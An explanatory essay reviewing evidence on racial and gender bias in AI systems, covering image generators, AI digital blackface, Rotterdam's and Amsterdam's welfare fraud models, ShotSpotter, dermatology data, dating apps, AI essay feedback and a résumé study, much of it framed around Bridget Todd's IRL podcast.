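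A test of two commercial image generators found a much stronger skew. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) prompted Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with "a person," "someone" and two similar phrases, using each phrase 400 times per model. DeepFace classified 96.4% of the 3,200 people as white. It classified 38 of OpenAI's 1,600 people as Black, and none of Google's. Only very widespread errors by DeepFace could account for these results.

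By default, Google's product generated 93.7% women, while OpenAI's generated 70.6% men. Both companies can draw on the same web, so the difference probably comes from how each selected its data or tuned its model. This gives Cole-Shephard's explanation some support, because a developer's decisions clearly affect who appears. Balestrio makes no claim about what either company intended.

Users can correct some of this by asking for a more varied group of people. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that this worked well with Google's Imagen 4.0 and poorly with OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected until everyone looked alike. Rewording a request would do little to help Lensa's customers, who had already supplied photos of the person they wanted in the image.

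### Rebeiz's pictures of Dakar

Linda Dounia Rebeiz, an artist in Dakar, Senegal, built her own training dataset after she asked an image generator for pictures of her home city and didn't like the results. Todd interviewed her for the July 2025 episode of *IRL* on AI in neighborhoods. Mozilla describes the episode as being about people who bring hidden technology into view.

Her approach addresses the cause of the fault. If the web has few good pictures of Dakar, or their captions are bad, someone who lives there can supply better ones and decide which to leave out. The main limitation is scale, because an artist can't replace hundreds of millions of scraped images. Artists who work this way commonly use a small dataset to further train a model already trained on web data, and the model may keep other patterns it learned from that data.

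Cole-Shephard doubted that AI was ready for companies to release such tools to everyone. She saw risks in all the apps and would not recommend a safer one. Her views are closer to Rebeiz's than this suggests, because she advised people who wanted AI art to learn how the algorithms work and build something themselves, or else pay a painter. She objected to people giving images of their faces to a company whose system they can't inspect.

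Still, a better dataset would not resolve her worry about blackmail, because a generator that draws every skin tone accurately would make more convincing fake nudes of Black women from stolen photos. By early 2026, thousands of men on X were using its chatbot, Grok, to make and share sexual images of women and girls without their consent, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. A company can prevent some of this abuse by delaying a release until the tool refuses such requests, which is the strongest argument for Cole-Shephard's position.

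### Digital blackface

Several of Todd's later episodes are about people who make racist pictures on purpose. In April 2026, she interviewed Jeremy Carrasco about AI-generated Black women that people use to sell pornography and goods. The month before, the BBC and a group called Riddance had published an investigation that found more than 100 social media accounts, run from 34 countries, posting sexual AI-generated images of Black women, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026). About 60 of the accounts promoted links to websites selling explicit AI-generated content, Atlanta Black Star (2026) reports.

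According to Atlanta Black Star, one account used videos of a Malaysian model and put an AI-generated Black woman's face on her body. Angel Nulani, one of the researchers who discovered the accounts, called them racist, citing their caricatures and "race-play terminology." She said they treated Black women as something to be "capitalised as part of the online porn machine."

Todd calls this digital blackface, in which people who are not Black use Black likenesses, voices or mannerisms online for attention or profit. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Digital blackface* includes deception among the purposes, so its definition would also cover the people Shafiqah Hudson caught impersonating Black women on social media, years before image generators could be used for this.

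Todd had applied the idea to AI in an earlier episode about FN Meka, a virtual rapper. According to Input's *Phew, Capitol Records has already been bullied out of deal*, Capitol Records signed FN Meka in mid-August 2022 and dropped the project after about two days of outrage over its use of racial slurs and its posts about police brutality. The activist group Industry Blackout called the character "a digital effigy."

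One of the people behind FN Meka replied that he was the only white person on "one of the most diverse teams you can get," according to Garbage Day's *Let's Talk About The "A.I. Rapper"*. If he was right, the project fits the definition of digital blackface poorly and is a counterexample to any simple version of Todd's claim that uniform teams cause the harm. Industry Blackout's objection would still hold because it concerned what the character did. People can likewise object to the 2026 accounts for using a caricature to sell pornography without knowing the race of every operator in 34 countries.

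Video generators made this much easier. In May 2025, Google released Veo 3, which makes realistic video from a written request. Todd devoted an episode to the results on June 24. *TikTok Minstrel Shows Are Mocking Black Women Using Digital Blackface* compares the videos to 19th-century minstrel shows, which reinforced a climate hostile to Black people. According to the episode's description, the first videos were well meant, but their popularity led copycats to make increasingly extreme ones. That December, Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business — and a political tool* (2025) described a fake video of Black women screaming and pounding on a door, captioned "store under attack."

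Fixing bias in a generator would not stop any of this. Auditors find bias by making neutral requests and counting who appears, and developers can respond by changing the data, retuning the model or holding back the release. The people making the copycat videos ask for the stereotype. Skewed training data may make sexualized depictions of Black women easier to produce, but a balanced generator would still produce them on request.

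Developers can block some requests, such as those to undress a real person. Racist caricature is harder to block because the same request might come from a Black comedian or a copycat, and because people can run open models such as Stable Diffusion on their own computers without company filters. Much of the moderation therefore falls to platforms, which can see what an account posts over time and where its links lead.

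TikTok removed about 20 of the accounts after the investigation came out, and Meta began looking into the ones on Instagram. The accounts had not disclosed that the women were AI-generated, according to the OECD's *TikTok and Instagram Ban Accounts for Unlabeled, Exploitative AI-Generated Black Female Avatars* (2026). TikTok has since told Black Enterprise that more than a billion videos on the platform carry an AI label. Labels help when the harm is deception, as in the app marketing with a fake Black woman that Todd covered in May 2026. They don't help the Malaysian model whose videos someone took without permission, and they make no difference when viewers already know the woman is fake and enjoy the caricature. Those cases call for removing the accounts and cutting off the income from their links, preferably before the press investigates.

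## Automated decisions in welfare, policing, health and dating

A score in a government database is harder to challenge than a racist video because the person it describes may never learn that the score exists. In *Crash Test Dummies*, a 2023 episode of Mozilla's *IRL*, Todd interviewed Justin-Casimir Braun, a journalist at Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit investigative newsroom in Europe. Braun had obtained one of these scoring systems and tested it.

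The system belonged to the Dutch city of Rotterdam, which pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model to give each of them a risk score between 0 and 1, the predicted chance that they were breaking welfare rules. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and Rotterdam took over development in 2018.

### How reporters obtained the model

Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. The city handed over the model itself when it faced possible court action (Pulitzer Center, *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, 2023).

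Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts summarizing each variable instead. Braun looked at the source code behind the charts and found the records of 12,707 real people, without names or postcodes. He told Todd that he danced in his kitchen for about ten minutes. The city asked Lighthouse to delete the records, but the newsroom decided to keep them until it had published.

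Reporters rarely get evidence as detailed as Rotterdam's. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers says that US agencies regularly turn him away by claiming trade secrets. But Rotterdam was the one city willing to be open, and nobody knows how typical its model was.

### How the city scored people

The 12,707 people were welfare recipients whom Rotterdam had already investigated, each labeled as having committed fraud or not. The software used these examples to build 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman. Each new tree corrected some of the earlier trees' errors, and the program combined the results into a score. People with scores in the top tenth were at risk of investigation, and the city investigated about 1,000 of them in an average year. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion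 Machines Methodology*, describe home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

The model used 315 variables, and 54 of them were caseworkers' impressions. Braun told Todd that caseworkers were instructed to note if a woman wasn't wearing makeup. The software turned any written comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so a note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as one saying the opposite.

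The training data had worse problems. Rotterdam had investigated some people at random and others because of anonymous tips or checks on a whole category, such as all the men in one postcode. If investigators had picked most men at random and most women after tips, the tips would probably have turned up more violations, and the model would have learned to associate women with fraud even if women broke the rules no more often. The reporters could not establish whether this had happened, but they found that the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Age affected the score more than anything else. The labels also did not distinguish honest paperwork mistakes from deliberate cheating.

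Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks found some violation in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" means the model found violations 1.5 times as often, roughly 32% of the people it picked had broken a rule, and the other two-thirds would have been investigated without having broken one.

### Changing one trait at a time

To measure the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the 12,707 records. They listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, left every other detail alone, and ran both through the model. A woman was 1.25 times as likely as an otherwise identical man to be placed in the high-risk group. They repeated the test for all 315 variables.

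The reporters also compared real groups without changing any traits. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the rate expected from their numbers. When the reporters gave everybody one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the parents' disadvantage therefore came from traits that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship.

Language had a larger effect. The model was 2.22 times as likely to rate people high-risk when every record was set to poor Dutch as when every record was set to good Dutch. It had no field for race, ethnicity or place of birth, but language can be a proxy for them. To illustrate this, the reporters started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th on a list where everyone above 27,000 was at risk of investigation. They then gave him the traits of "Yusef," an invented immigrant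 from Iraq.

| Change to his record | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 |
| Lives with roommates in a mostly migrant neighborhood | 5,245 | 25,456 |
| Caseworker doubts he will find a job | 3,290 | 28,746 |

Yusef is now classed as high-risk, though the data doesn't include his ethnicity. If the other two steps had stayed the same size, he would have reached only about 25,350 without the language change, which is below the cutoff. They might not have, because the answer to one question in a decision tree determines which question comes next. Deleting the language variables would also leave those for neighborhood and roommates, which can reveal much the same thing. The language penalty was not uniform, since Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were underrepresented in the high-risk group.

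Todd told listeners that the model flagged women with migration backgrounds at higher rates. In the closest test, an invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high-risk as a single Dutch man. This supports her claim, but the two profiles differ in many traits, so the gap does not measure the effect of being a migrant woman alone.

A defender of the model could argue that some groups break the rules more often, and the reporters couldn't rule this out because Rotterdam withheld the labels showing who had committed fraud. Even those labels would partly reflect whom the city had chosen to investigate. The legal objection to the language variables doesn't depend on the labels. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights found that using language to select people as high-risk is indirect discrimination by origin.

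### Rotterdam's response

The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had never run a bias check included in the model's code, though its director of income said it had run similar ones. It changed the variables four times before suspending the model in 2021, and later agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It was still working on a replacement after the investigation, but had decided against one by the time of Todd's episode.

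Todd concluded that the welfare system's bias comes from people, but that algorithms "can really amplify it." Confirming that a model did so requires comparing it with caseworkers who chose people without it. Amsterdam made that comparison, but Rotterdam's records don't provide one.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Another guest on the episode, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, said that anyone a system affects should be in the room when people design it. Amsterdam came close to trying this with Smart Check, a model to screen new welfare applications that it began designing in 2019. From 2021 the city consulted its Participation Council, a committee that included benefits recipients and their advocates. The council's criticism led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to drop the whole project, but the city went ahead,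 according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Smart Check used 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and postcode. The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of every group. The model failed the first test because it wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But it also correctly flagged far more non-Dutch applicants. Measured by the share of flags that were wrong, the model was unfair to Dutch applicants, at 40% compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants.

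No adjustment could have fixed both gaps. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that when groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, making a model fairer by one of these measures makes it less fair by another. Someone therefore has to decide which mistake matters more, and Amsterdam chose its measure because a needless investigation hurts the applicant.

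To correct the model, the city gave less weight in the training data to people with non-Western nationalities whose applications had needed investigating, and more weight to those whose applications had not. It did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. This nearly closed the gap on the old applications, and the city tried the model on almost 1,600 new ones in 2023. The table shows which group each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

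| Process | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, old applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live trial | Dutch | Women |

In the trial, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people for investigation than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed, and with so few applications, some of the change may be due to chance. The city stopped the trial in November 2023 after spending roughly €500,000.

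The first model was biased in the opposite direction from the caseworkers, so it did not simply amplify their bias. That counts against Todd's account, at least in this case. Because the caseworkers had their own bias, scrapping the model did not make the process fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, complained that the city had gone back to biased human decisions. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers were biased and said the council had always said so.

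Testing protected people in Amsterdam, where officials found the problem within months and stopped. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its model for about four years. But the council objected to scoring welfare applicants at all, and Amsterdam's tests could not settle whether a city should do that. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser who opposed the project, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

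### Gunshot detection in Chicago

In July 2025, Todd's *IRL* guests included Nat Palmer, who helped lead a campaign against AI surveillance that Mozilla says brought armed police into Chicago neighborhoods. The system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones and machine learning to locate gunfire and alert police. Chicago put it in high-crime areas, according to Undark's *In some cities, second thoughts about gunshot detection sensors* (2024). A ShotSpotter alert sent police to the area where an officer killed Adam Toledo, a seventh grader whose raised hands were empty. The Flaw reports that protesters turned their attention to the company in the following months.

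The evidence on ShotSpotter comes mostly from official and academic reviews. Deborah Witzburg, of the Chicago inspector general's office, examined police and emergency records and found that they could not prove an operational benefit, as she explained in Chicago Justice Project's *Deborah Witzburg Interview on ShotSpotter*. A later study of Chicago and Kansas City found that the system neither reduced gun crime nor increased arrests or convictions for it, according to Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024). Supporters, including a former police superintendent, said it saved lives by getting officers to shootings faster. But the economist Michael Topper and his co-authors found that police using it took longer to respond to 911 calls, according to WBEZ's *Research finds ShotSpotter slows police responses to 911 calls*.

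None of these reviews tested whether the microphones mistake sounds more often in Black neighborhoods. The case for racial harm depends on where the sensors are. Cool Zone Media's *The ShotSpotter Leaks* (2024) features two reporters who obtained leaked data on sensor locations. Even a perfectly accurate system would send officers only to places with sensors, and the campaign's organizers considered each resulting police encounter dangerous. Better accuracy would not address that objection, as with police facial recognition. The city could reply that it put sensors where the shootings were, but this defense is weak if the sensors don't reduce shootings.

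Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract, then began looking for a replacement within months, according to City Cast Chicago's *Replacing ShotSpotter, Debating Neighborhood Lines, and Black Restaurant Week*.

### Missing pictures of Black skin

Todd featured Avery Smith, a software engineer in Maryland, in a September 2022 episode on AI in medicine. His wife, LaToya, died of melanoma in 2011, about 18 months after her diagnosis. Smith had created the Black Skin Health AI Dataset and Melalogic, an app that offers skin health resources for people with dark skin. Like Rebeiz with her pictures of Dakar, he worked to fill a gap in the data. Solutions Journalism Exchange reports that he was collecting pictures from the public because diagnostic software learns from images that mostly show white skin.

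Smith's evidence is that Black patients are more likely to die of melanoma and often have more advanced disease at diagnosis, according to a paper he worked on that Technical.ly describes. The paper argues that they should not miss out on early detection by AI just because the cancer is more common in white people. The higher death rate shows why this matters, but it can't be attributed to the software, since late diagnosis and poor care can also cause it.

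A model trained on few images of dark-skinned patients will probably do worse on them. Researchers would have to test it on images of light and dark skin with confirmed diagnoses to measure how much worse. Crowdsourced images are less useful for this unless a biopsy has confirmed each diagnosis.

### What interviews can show about dating apps

The sociologist Apryl Williams spoke to over 100 people who use dating apps for her book *Not My Type*. She was a guest on a June 2025 episode of *IRL*, which Todd's own iHeartPodcasts show also released as *How Dating Apps Are Failing Black Women*. According to the episode's description, the apps "aren't broken; they're working exactly as designed." Williams argues that they automate sexual racism by suggesting partners according to beauty standards rooted in whiteness. In her essay *Will AI Change How Black Women Date?*, she recalls that her Tinder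 matches seemed more interested in discussing her race than in getting to know her.

Interviews are good evidence of what happens to users and how it affects them. If dozens of Black women who don't know each other describe the same experience, it probably isn't a coincidence. Interviews can also reveal problems the company never thought to measure.

Interviews with dating app users can't separate the algorithm's effects from other users' choices. A Black woman may get few matches because the app rarely shows her profile, because people who see it reject her, or because the app learned from earlier rejections to show it less. All three would feel the same to her. Telling them apart would require records of who saw each profile, or matched test profiles that differ only in race. Interviews also can't establish what the designers intended, so "exactly as designed" overstates the evidence if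 it means the companies wanted this result.

Williams's book combines interviews with technical analysis and a history of racism and romance in America, according to Harvard Gazette's *How dating sites automate racism* (2024). The Rotterdam investigation shows how well interviews and technical analysis can work together, because the reporters used more than a dozen interviews with people who had been investigated for fraud to choose which combinations of traits to test. Dating companies have not given outsiders the kind of access the Rotterdam reporters had, and Williams is calling for more transparency.

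### AI feedback on students' essays

Todd's May 8, 2026 roundup covered bias in AI feedback on students' work. The source for that item is most likely *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), a Stanford study from that spring that fits the topic and date. The study used the same basic method as the Rotterdam investigation, with essays instead of welfare records.

The researchers took 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders and asked four language models to comment on them as a middle school English teacher would. They repeated the request with one added sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White." The essay stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the comments came from the added sentence. They then identified the words that most distinguished one set of comments from another.

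The models' comments to Black students used words like "powerful" and "excellent" more often, and words like "evidence," "claim" and "unclear" less often. Comments to Hispanic students focused on correct English. Comments to girls included "I love" more often, and white students got more advice on argument and evidence. A student who is told only that her story is powerful doesn't learn that her second paragraph has no evidence.

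When the researchers described a student as Black, the 20 words most distinctive of feedback to Black students rose from about 1.0% to 2.9% of the words counted. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had picked those words for being more common in that feedback, so the examples are more persuasive than the percentage. When the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha, the effects were smaller and less consistent, so a teacher who never mentions race to the software would probably see a weaker version of the problem.

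The study did not measure whether the feedback changed how well students wrote. Its models, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are also well behind current ones, which may respond differently.

### The résumé study

The phrase "AI Is Penalizing Women" in the title of Todd's May 29 roundup refers to a study of how people, not AI systems, judged job candidates. Zehra Chatoo, a former Meta strategist who founded a think tank, used AI to write identical résumés for Emily Clarke and James Clarke. She surveyed 1,000 British adults, telling them that the candidate had used AI. *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026) reports that reviewers were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's, and twice as likely to doubt her competence. One said of Emily, "She can't even write a CV herself," while another said James had "just needed a bit of help."

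People judged the candidates in this experiment, so it is evidence of a different problem from algorithmic bias, which is that women are judged more harshly than men for using AI and may reasonably avoid it. Even that conclusion requires a comparison group of reviewers who believed the candidates had written the résumés themselves, and Pringle does not describe one. Without it, the gap could come from sexism in how people judge résumés that has nothing to do with AI.

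The relative figures are also hard to interpret, since "22% more likely" could mean a rise from 50% to 61% or from 5% to about 6%. The episode's notes on iHeartPodcasts warn that Chatoo had not made the study's details public and point listeners to a similar résumé experiment from 1999 that was "properly published."

A study reported three days before Todd's episode is more relevant to bias in hiring software itself. Lichtenberg (2026) says in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that the bias affected more than a quarter of Black applicants.
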